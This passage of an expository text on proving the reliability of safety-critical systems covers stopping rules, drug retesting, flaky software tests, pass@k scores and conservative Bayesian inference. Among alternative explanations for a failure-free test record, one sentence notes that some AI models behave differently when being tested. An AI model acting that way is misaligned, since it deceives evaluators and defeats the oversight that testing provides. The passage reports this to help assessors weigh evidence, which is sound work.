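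They propose making the next test depend on all earlier results. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This is pessimistic for a finished reactor system, because it assigns a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half of demands, but it leads to almost the same totals as classical statistics. After r failures in n demands, the posterior is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, where p is the pfd. Testing ends when the posterior probability that the pfd is below 0.001 reaches at least 99%. This takes 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two.

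If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the system must complete another 5,635 demands without failing. If it comes on the first demand, the system must complete another 6,634. But if it comes on demand 4,602, at the end of the first test, only 2,033 more are needed, so the second test is easier than the first.

Littlewood and Wright find this last result unsatisfactory and prefer a second rule. A 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001 leaves a 1% probability that it is higher, possibly much higher. The people running the reactor care more about whether the system will work on future demands. With a uniform prior, the probability that it fails the next demand is (r + 1)/(n + 2). One failure doubles the numerator, so the engineers need about twice as many demands to bring the probability back down.

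A probability of about 99% that the system survives its next 46 demands requires a total of 4,602 test demands with no failures, or 9,229 with one. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the next test has 4,627 demands, so under this rule a failed test is always followed by a longer one.

The engineers on the reactor project drew their demands at random but ran them in batches, one for each type of accident, such as a pipe break. The first failure they saw wasn't necessarily the first in the random order, so they couldn't stop there. They had to finish the test and use the total number of failures.

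### What a repair does to earlier evidence

All of these totals assume that the pfd stays the same, even though the developers have changed the software between tests. Littlewood and Wright accept that removing a fault should lower the pfd, but they give no credit for the repair because nobody knows how large the reduction is. The little evidence available suggests that some faults contribute thousands of times less to the pfd than others.

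A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Wright concede that their model leaves this out and that a model including it would be difficult to build.

Suppose the counterclaim is that the repair has introduced a serious fault. The old version would have passed its earlier demands just as often whether or not this is true, so those passes have a likelihood ratio of 1. Like the test oracle's validation results, they came from a previous version of the system, and only demands made after the repair can reveal such a fault.

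The earlier failure may still be informative, because it could indicate poor development practices or an overcomplicated design, and the repair changes neither. An assessor could reasonably count the failure as evidence but disregard the successful demands before it. Under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, this would mean treating the failure as if it had happened on the first demand and requiring another 6,634 demands. Repeating the original test would require about 4,600.

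### Does it matter why the testing stopped?

Statisticians disagree about whether a stopping rule affects the strength of evidence once the whole record is known. The usual example is a coin that comes up heads 3 times in 12 tosses. If the experimenter planned to toss it 12 times, a fair coin would have a 7.3% chance of giving 3 or fewer heads. If the plan was to stop at the third head, a fair coin would have a 3.3% chance of needing 12 or more tosses. At the conventional 5% threshold, the same tosses are significant evidence of bias under the second plan but not under the first.

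If h is the probability of heads, the data have probability 220h³(1 − h)⁹ under the first plan and 55h³(1 − h)⁹ under the second. The constants cancel when we compare one value of h with another, so the likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. According to the likelihood principle, the plan should therefore not affect what we infer about the coin from the tosses. Anyone who applies Good's measure to a complete record must accept the same conclusion.

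Suppose the reactor's record shows 6,636 demands with one failure, on demand 1,000. If the pfd is p, the probability of this exact sequence is p(1 − p)⁶⁶³⁵. The likelihood ratio between pfds of 0.0001 and 0.001 is therefore 39, whether the engineers chose 6,636 demands in advance or extended a shorter test after the failure.

A classical statistician can fairly object that extending the test after a failure gives a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose the engineers first aim for 4,603 demands, extend the test to 6,636 if there is one failure, and extend it to 8,403 if there is a second. If any one of these totals were the only plan, a system with a pfd of 0.001 would have a 1% chance of passing. With all three, its chance is about 2%, and further extensions would raise it again.

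However, extending a test can achieve only so much. Suppose developers keep testing until their complete record is at least k times as probable under one pfd as under another. The probabilities of all the records at which they could stop add up to at most 1 under the first pfd, so they add up to at most 1/k under the second. If the second pfd is the true one, the developers have at most a 1 in 39 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 39, whatever stopping rule they use.

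The statistician Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that the likelihood principle follows from two simpler principles. He later rejected the likelihood principle because he wanted methods that limit how often people are seriously misled. Statisticians and philosophers still argue about whether his derivation works.

Neither side has to defend the "passed N tests" report, because it omits part of the record. The reader learns only that the engineers obtained N passes, and the probability of that depends on when they planned to stop testing. Nobody who saw a complete log of 9,206 demands and 4,603 failures would think the system reliable, whatever the stopping plan.

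### Drug batches

Drug manufacturers test samples from each batch before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) reports that inspectors found some firms repeating a test until they got a passing result and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance".

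Suppose a good batch passes a test with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.3. A pass on a single test has a likelihood ratio of 3.2. If the laboratory may test up to ten times and report any pass, a good batch is almost certain to get one and a bad batch gets one with probability 0.97, so the ratio falls to 1.03.

A retest can be legitimate, because the laboratory may have made a mistake. Under FDA guidance, firms should set the maximum number of retests in advance, not change it in response to the results, and report every result. They may invalidate a failing result only if they can document an event in the test that reasonably explains it. Fixing the number in advance also makes omissions easier to spot, since an inspector knows how many results to expect.

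FDA can allow a firm to release a batch despite a failing result. In one of its examples, the acceptable range for a drug's strength is 90% to 110%. The first result is 89.5%, and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a thorough investigation finds no laboratory or production error and the batch's other tests agree with the retests, the firm might decide to release it. FDA is much more wary of averaging results. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is just acceptable, but the two retests tend to confirm that the first result was right.

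In 1993, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey examined Barr's retesting in detail in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc., et al*. Barr had previously rejected failing results because retests passed. By the trial, it had a new procedure for chemical tests. If a result failed and the laboratory found no cause, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of the three results was acceptable, Barr released the batch.

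The court ruled that Barr couldn't rely on this two-out-of-three procedure, because the number of retests should depend on the history of the product and the batch. It cited testimony that 3 passes out of 4, or 5 out of 6, were not enough to overcome a failing result, but that 7 out of 8 might be. FDA's example of a batch that a firm might release also has 7 passes out of 8.

The court also rejected the government's position that a firm must reject a batch after a single failing result unless it can invalidate that result. But it held that when a firm uses past results to show that its manufacturing process works, it must include every failure it can't explain. According to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*, the judge stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until it had validated the processes for making them.

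### Software tests rerun until they pass

Software developers face a similar problem with "flaky" tests, which can both pass and fail on the same version of a program. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examines how developers of the Chromium web browser handle them. When one of Chromium's roughly 200,000 automated tests fails, the testing system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and accepts the new version of the browser.

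Haben and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive builds from 2022 and counted 1,833,831 failures by tests that later passed and 17,171 by tests that failed every rerun. If developers had to investigate every failure, 99% of their effort would apparently go to false alarms.

However, the rerun procedure itself produces these labels. A fault that makes a test fail every time will always stop the build. A fault that makes it fail half the time stops the build only if all six runs fail, which has a probability of 1/64. A fault that makes it fail nine times in ten still gets through 47% of the time. The 99% figure therefore includes an unknown number of real but intermittent faults.

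One example in the study is a printing test that timed out on its first run and passed on its second. The developers found that it used so much graphics memory that it occasionally crashed the graphics process. Occasional crashes may be tolerable in a browser, but if a reactor protection system fails on the first demand, that failure counts even if the system works on the second try.

Haben and colleagues also trained a model to recognise flaky tests from their code. When it labelled a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time. But it gave this label to 98.9% of the flaky failures and 76.2% of the failures that had persisted through every rerun, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. As with the careless software inspection team, the high posterior comes almost entirely from the prior, because 98.9% of all the failures in the evaluation were flaky.

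Ignoring tests with a history of flakiness wouldn't solve the problem either, since about a third of the persistent failures came from such tests.

### One success in k attempts, or all k

AI developers often give a model several attempts at the same task. A benchmark score called pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter score, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, then

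pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

With s = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@k is 0.9999, while the probability that all k attempts succeed is 0.66. As k increases, pass@k approaches 1 for any model that ever succeeds, just as any system with a pfd below 1 will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored.

Pass@k can still be a sensible score when a computer can check each answer, as it can with a formal proof, because one correct answer among many may be all the user needs. But a high pass@k score is weak evidence that the model's next answer will be correct.

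*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of score on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times, and the researchers calculated both scores from the number of correct answers. For example, if a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, any four of its attempts include a success, so pass@4 is 1. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 1/3.

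The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they needed only one correct answer in 16 attempts, four on each variant, they all scored 100%. When all 16 answers had to be correct, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The table compares the highest-ranked of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with the lowest-ranked, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to show how much the choice of score matters. The likelihood ratio is GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success divided by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's.

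| What counts as a success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 16 attempts correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 1.01 |
| A single attempt correct | 97.8% | 68.7% | 1.42 |
| All 16 attempts correct | 92.4% | 18.6% | 4.97 |

A success of the first kind barely helps distinguish the two models, even though one is wrong on nearly a third of its single attempts.

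The scores for all 16 attempts also show why treating failures as independent can be a mistake. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance on every attempt, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does so 92.4% of the time because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. More attempts would help little on these questions, and a user who never asks them would find the model more reliable than the benchmark suggests.

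Kelly and colleagues also built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Its scores are therefore useful for comparing models and ways of counting success, but they don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Such an estimate would require questions that follow the operational profile, as the demands in a reactor test do.

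## Weighing a failure-free record against a range of unreliable systems

The likelihood ratios given so far for reactor tests compare one pfd with another, such as 0.0001 with 0.001. But if the claim is that the pfd is below 0.001, the counterclaim is that it is 0.001 or higher, which covers systems that just miss the target, systems that fail half the time and systems that never work. Each has a different chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure, so P(E|not-C) has no single value until someone decides how plausible each kind of unreliable system was before the test.

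Suppose there were only two kinds of unreliable system, with pfds of 0.001 and 0.01. The first passes with probability 0.01 and the second practically never does. If an assessor thinks the two kinds are equally common, P(E|not-C) is 0.005. If the assessor thinks nine in ten unreliable systems are of the worse kind, P(E|not-C) is 0.001, and the likelihood ratio for the same test record is five times as large.

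With a continuous range of pfds, P(E|not-C) is the average of (1 − p)⁴⁶⁰³ over the unreliable systems, weighted by how plausible each pfd p was beforehand. P(E|C) is the same kind of average over the reliable systems.

### One record, four likelihood ratios

The table shows the weight of a record of 4,603 failure-free demands under four sets of assumptions. "Even" means every pfd in the range was equally plausible before the test.

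| Reliable systems | Unreliable systems | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pfd of 0 | pfd of 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Even from 0 to 0.001 | pfd of 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.01 | 21.5 |
| Even from 0 to 0.001 | Even from 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.215 | 0.0021 | 100 |
| Even from 0 to 0.001 | Even from 0.001 to 1 | 0.215 | 0.0000022 | 99,000 |

The first row compares a fault-free system, which is certain to pass, with one exactly at the boundary. In the second row, the reliable systems are imperfect. One with a pfd of 0.0005 comfortably meets the target but has only a 10% chance of passing, and systems like it bring the average chance down to 0.215.

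The last row uses Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior, which gives about 99% of the unreliable systems a pfd above 0.01. Each of these has less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of passing, which lowers the average chance across all unreliable systems to about two in a million. On Good's measure, the record has a weight of 16.6 bits, compared with 4.4 bits in the second row. Most of the increase comes from ruling out systems so unreliable that a competent reactor supplier was unlikely to have built one.

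A likelihood ratio of 99,000 gives a posterior probability of only about 99% here, because the same prior that makes the ratio so large gives the claim a probability of 0.001 before the test. That probability is equivalent to odds of 1 to 999, and multiplying these odds by 99,000 gives posterior odds of about 99 to 1.

An assessor who makes the third row's assumptions and considers the claim as likely to be true as false starts with odds of 1, multiplies them by 100, and also ends up 99% confident. The two assessors are equally confident in the claim but disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the weight of the evidence. The first had put almost all of the prior probability on pfds above 0.002, and the test reduced the probability of those pfds to almost nothing.

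A weight therefore means little unless the assessor states which unreliable systems it covers. A cautious reviewer can ask for the ratio against the boundary system, since every worse system had a smaller chance of passing. With reliable systems spread evenly from 0 to 0.001, the ratio can't fall below 21.5. The ratio can be much lower if the reliable systems are close to the boundary. A system with a pfd of 0.0009 meets the target, but it is only 1.6 times as likely to produce the record as a system with a pfd of 0.001.

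### Good's two worlds of ravens

Sometimes an observation that seems to support a claim is evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this for safety assessors with an example from I. J. Good. The claim is that all the ravens in our world are black, and we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven.

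The probability of observing a black raven is about 0.0001 in the first world and 0.001 in the second. The likelihood ratio for the claim is therefore 0.1, or −3.3 bits on Good's measure. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 0.5 to 0.09. It falls even though the bird fits the claim, because black ravens are ten times as common in the world that also has a white one.

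The philosopher Carl Hempel, who posed the raven paradox, objected that we should consider the black raven by itself, without such background information. Safety assessors can't follow this advice, because they need background information to estimate P(E|not-C).

Similarly, suppose the claim is that a power station is well run, and its protection system successfully carries out an emergency shutdown. If badly run stations get into dangerous conditions ten times as often as well-run ones, the shutdown is evidence that the station is badly run, even though it is also evidence that the protection system works.

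Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors should consider alternative explanations and may need more evidence to rule them out. In Good's example, a random sample of 20,000 birds would help, because it would contain about 2 ravens in the first world and 20 in the second.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor rarely has good grounds for a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible range of pfds. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that people often choose one because it seems plausible or makes the mathematics easy, and so add unjustified assumptions. These assumptions can strongly affect the conclusion when a test has produced few failures or none.

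Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which a group including Bloomfield and Littlewood introduced in 2011, needs only a few prior beliefs. Suppose the developers of the reactor system aimed for a pfd of 0.0001, ten times better than required. Experience with similar projects makes the assessor 90% confident that they achieved it. The assessor doesn't say how the 90% is distributed below 0.0001 or the other 10% above it.

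Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and CBI finds the one that gives the claim the lowest posterior probability. For a failure-free record, that prior puts all of the 90% at 0.0001, where a system that meets the developers' goal is least likely to pass, and the remaining 10% at 0.001, where an unreliable system is most likely to pass.

The likelihood ratio between these two pfds is 63, as before, so by Bayes' rule the assessor's prior odds of 9 become posterior odds of about 570, a confidence of 99.8%. Every other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives at least this much confidence. If the assessor had been only 10% confident that the developers had met their goal, the guaranteed minimum would be about 88%.

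In general, suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the pfd is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding bound b. After n failure-free demands, the lowest possible posterior odds are

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]ⁿ

The goal has to be stricter than the bound, because if ε and b are equal, the expression in square brackets is 1 and testing adds nothing to the guaranteed confidence. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has not committed to any belief about how far below the goal the pfd might be.

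### Miles without a fatality

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

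Suppose instead that an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, well-verified safety system backs up the machine learning. CBI then requires only 69 million miles, compared with 476 million for an assessor who starts with 10% confidence.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio each assessor needs to reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. The first starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs a ratio of only 2.1, while the second starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 171. After 69 million miles, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 47% chance of a clean record. Most of the first assessor's confidence therefore comes from the 90% prior, so a reviewer should examine the evidence for that prior at least as closely as the mileage.

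CBI can also require far more evidence than other methods, especially after a failure. After one fatality, supporting a stricter bound of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion with CBI, even when CBI starts with 90% prior confidence in the same goal.

### How pessimistic is the worst case?

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) revisited Littlewood and Wright's second stopping rule, which requires a probability of about 99% that the system will survive its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, meeting the rule takes 4,602 failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the probability of failure on demand (pfd): up to 0.000001, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and above 0.0001.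 The worst prior consistent with these probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

According to their formula, this worst prior puts 99.99% of its probability on a pfd of about 0.00024. A system with that pfd can survive a long test and still have just over a 1% chance of failing in the next 46 demands. A much less reliable system would probably have failed during the test, and a much more reliable one would almost certainly survive those 46 demands.

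Salako and Muhammad accept the natural objection that such a prior doesn't describe the assessor's actual beliefs. They use it to show what the stated beliefs fail to rule out.

The guaranteed probability of future success can be zero even when a system has failed only once in a million demands. Suppose an assessor divides the possible pfds into only two ranges. The worst prior puts the lower range's probability on a pfd of 0, which the failure rules out, and the rest arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1. After the test, the only systems still possible are those that fail on almost every demand.

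Salako and Muhammad call it "misguided" to dismiss this answer as too conservative, because the assessor never offered a belief that would exclude it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a zero obtained this way reflects the assessor's stated beliefs more than the system. The assessor can avoid it by justifying a belief about a third range. The choice of ranges also affects less extreme results. If the second range ends at 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the number of failure-free demands required falls from 46,861 to 40,440.

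Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the probability of failure on demand is below a bound, may not be the worst for another, such as the expected number of failures. An assessor who reuses the first prior for the second question can end up with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Missing details in the test record can cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an analysis meant to be conservative can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

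### Targets of one in a billion

The number of demands needed is inversely proportional to the target pfd. The table gives the failure-free demands needed for 99% classical confidence, and how long they would take at one per second.

| Target pfd | Failure-free demands | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 77 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 13 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 18 months |
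| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 146 years |

Each of these records has a likelihood ratio of 100 for a fault-free system against one exactly at the target. The longer tests cost more but don't provide stronger evidence, because they apply to a stricter claim.

Regulators do set targets this strict. In civil aviation, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They objected that nobody could show that complex software met the target.

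They considered an observer who has no prior belief about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives a 50:50 chance of another thousand. To expect an even chance of surviving a billion hours, an observer would first have to see the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but nearly all of the confidence would then come from those beliefs. Someone who wants an even chance of surviving a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before the test that the system has that chance.

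Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could justify such a belief. One source is the developers' record. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding, which is 92% after ten successes in ten attempts. This assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a good way to measure similarity between software projects.

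Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. But the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs may contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these sources of evidence would help, but not enough to reach the most demanding targets.

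Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but tests of such expensive systems rarely used more than ten copies.

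Reliability growth models use the failures found during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the target reliability would mean removing 23 bugs. The last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take an expected 340,000 years of testing.

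Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month in use, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This could help with a protection system that seldom has to act, provided each simulated emergency is quick to run and check. It doesn't help with flight control software, because that handles at least ten inputs a second.

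### Later replies

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after two decades and still considered its basic message valid. They noted that the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor design, required a protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁹. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but with enough demands, doubts about things such as the test oracle matter more than the length of the test.

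Littlewood and Strigini also replied that their 1993 paper had set no fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, and that what can be shown depends on the system and the available evidence. Other authors had commonly cited the paper as setting such a limit, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with engineers who had argued that, since nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ statistically, aviation regulators were right to certify software according to how its developers had worked. If they were writing the paper again, their main change would probably be to put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim, given the doubts about its evidence and assumptions. They also argued that good development practices may prevent faults altogether, so such practices are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular failure rate.

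Bloomfield and Rushby use the same idea to explain why certified aircraft have been so safe. A system without critical faults survives any number of flights. The probability that a system survives n flights is therefore

P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the probability of failure per flight if the system has faults. If assessors are 90% confident that there are no critical faults, the result can't fall below 0.9, however large n becomes. Nobody has to be 99.9999999% confident of anything.

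A 10% chance of faults would still be too high for an industry that certifies many types of aircraft, so Bloomfield and Rushby add CBI and operating experience. Suppose the assessors are 90% confident that a system has no faults and have seen it complete 1,000 flights without failing. Under the worst assumption about f, the probability that it survives the next 1,000 flights is 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, with no prior belief, would put this probability at 50%. The worst-case probability for the next 9,000 flights is 93%.

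Flight tests can't support a prediction for the whole life of an aircraft type. By 2019 the Airbus A320 series had made more than 150 million flights, while a new type might make about 1,000 before certification. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that regulators at first need only enough confidence for perhaps six months with a small fleet. Those months then provide the evidence for a longer period with a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "bootstrapping".

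Early on, the argument depends almost entirely on the initial 90%, because a thousand successful flights have a likelihood ratio of only 1.0001 for a fault-free system against one that fails once in 10 million flights. But 90% is far easier to attain than the figure Littlewood and Strigini were asked to accept. By their formula, eight fault-free systems in eight attempts would justify 90% for someone with no other information.

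The formula works only if the new system resembles the earlier ones. The Boeing 737 Max was certified, but design faults in its flight control software led to two fatal crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that Boeing was not following established safety requirements and that oversight by the US regulator was weak. If so, assessors who based their prior on the good record of earlier aircraft would have started with too much confidence.

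## Other explanations for a failure-free record

The likelihood ratios calculated so far for failure-free tests assume that an unreliable system's failures would show up in the record, but they might not. The test oracle may record failures as successes. The program that generates the demands may never produce the kind the system handles badly. The engineers may have tested a different version of the software from the one they will install. Failures may also come in clusters, so a system that passes one demand will probably pass the next thousand. Some AI models behave differently when someone is testing them.

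In Assurance 2.0, side-claims on the evidence step cover most of these possibilities. Bloomfield and Rushby want separate evidence that the engineers tested the real system, that the oracle and measuring equipment are trustworthy, and that the test procedure was sound and correctly followed.

### A ceiling on the likelihood ratio

Let w be the probability that, if the claim is false, the record would be clean for one of these reasons. P(E|not-C) is then at least w, however many tests the engineers run. Since P(E|C) can't exceed 1,

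P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) ≤ 1/w

If w is 0.05, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, which is 4.3 bits on Good's measure. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure can't exceed (20 − 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.905. An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the claim can't become more than about 95% confident.

Even fairly short tests come close to this ceiling. Without other explanations, 4,603 failure-free demands give a likelihood ratio of 100 for a fault-free system against one with a pfd of 0.001. With w = 0.05, the unreliable system produces a clean record with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, and the ratio falls to 16.8. Doubling the test to 9,206 demands then raises the ratio only to just under 20, compared with 10,000 if there were no other explanations.

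In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. Cryptographers check whether a large number is prime by repeating a randomised test, and each repetition makes it less likely that a non-prime number will pass. Some analyses of these tests ignore faults that could affect every repetition at once. Gunn and colleagues calculate that such analyses can underestimate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

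### When a record is too clean

A long failure-free record can count against a claim. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 easily meets a target of 0.001, but it should fail about five times in 50,000 demands. If the log shows no failures at all, a reader has reason to doubt that the log is accurate.

For example, suppose reliable systems have a pfd of 0.0001 and unreliable ones have a pfd of 0.001. Suppose also that the oracle misses every failure in 5% of projects that produce an unreliable system, but only 1% of those that produce a reliable one. The rates might differ because a team that misunderstands the requirements is likely to get both the system and the oracle wrong.

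| Failure-free demands | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.056 | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.33 |

The ratio peaks at about 5,000 demands, and every success after that lowers it. Beyond about 32,000 demands, a bad oracle explains the lack of failures better than a good system does. The ratio is then below 1, so the record as a whole is evidence that the system is unreliable.

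*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a more dramatic example. An assessor is 99.6% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than 0.001, but after the system completes 17,921 demands without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%. The assessor had expected a system built to a correct specification to have a pfd of about 0.0004, and so to fail about seven times in that many demands. The absence of failures therefore raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%.

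A clean record can't count against the claim that the system has no faults at all. A fault-free system never fails, so in Littlewood and Wright's model P(E|C) is 1 and the likelihood ratio of a clean record is at least 1.

### Tests that succeed or fail together

Failures can cluster for ordinary reasons. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row, and one failure may corrupt a program's memory and cause others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to cases where an assessor isn't sure that the tests are independent.

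Their model has two unknowns: the pfd, x, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is greater than x, they are positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ is 1, the expression in square brackets is also 1, so a system that passes the first demand passes all the others. The probability of a clean record is then 1 − x however many demands the test includes, and the whole test provides no more evidence than a single demand.

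The model assumes that the pfd stays constant, that each result depends directly only on the one before, and that the type of correlation never changes. The assessor states their confidence that the developers met their pfd goal and their confidence that the tests are correlated. CBI then finds the worst prior consistent with these beliefs.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is no higher than 0.00001 and wants to show that it is below 0.0001. Suppose the assessor also gives a 1% probability to positive correlation. By their formula, the guaranteed confidence rises to about 97.5% after 55,000 failure-free demands. It then falls to 34% after 500,000 demands and to less than 1% after a million.

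The worst prior assigns the 1% probability to a system whose failures are fully correlated (λ = 1) and whose probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at the 0.0001 bound. That system has a 99.99% chance of a failure-free record of any length, whereas a system with independent failures and a pfd of 0.00001 has less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 demands without a failure. After 500,000 failure-free demands, the probability that the system is the correlated one has risen from 1% to 66%.

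Even a tiny doubt that the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the pfd. In one of Salako and Zhao's cases, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident after 100,000 failure-free demands that the pfd is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1.

The result is less severe if the system may be fault-free, because such a system never becomes an unlikely explanation. Further successes then never lower the guaranteed confidence, but it levels off at

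θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

where θ is the prior probability that the system is fault-free, φ is the prior probability of positive correlation, and b is the bound on the pfd. With θ = 0.7, φ = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, the limit is 98.6%.

The 1/w ceiling applies here too. The assessor gives faulty systems a probability of 0.3, and the correlated system accounts for 0.01 of that, so w is about 1/30. Failure-free tests can therefore raise the prior odds of 70 to 30 by a factor of at most 30, to 70 to 1. They also raise the probability of the correlated system from 1% to 1.4%, because they eliminate only the faulty systems that would have failed.

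Taken literally, Salako and Zhao's worst case is not very worrying, because a system with λ = 1 that has passed one demand will never fail. Its pfd of 0.0001 describes a risk that is already over. They acknowledge that the probability of future failure-free operation would be worth studying as well as the pfd. The result is more worrying when a faulty oracle or test generator produces the same failure-free record, because such a fault does nothing to prevent failures in use.

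A few failures during testing can help rule out the pessimistic explanations. If a system fails once and later succeeds, λ can't be 1, and with enough further successes the guaranteed confidence can approach 100%, though this may take much more testing. This doesn't work if the assessor starts with too much belief in correlation. For example, if the failures are isolated and the assessor thought positive correlation at least as probable as the developers meeting their goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero however long the test continues. Salako and Zhao advise assessors in this position to look for stronger evidence of reliability before testing.

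### More tests or a different kind of evidence

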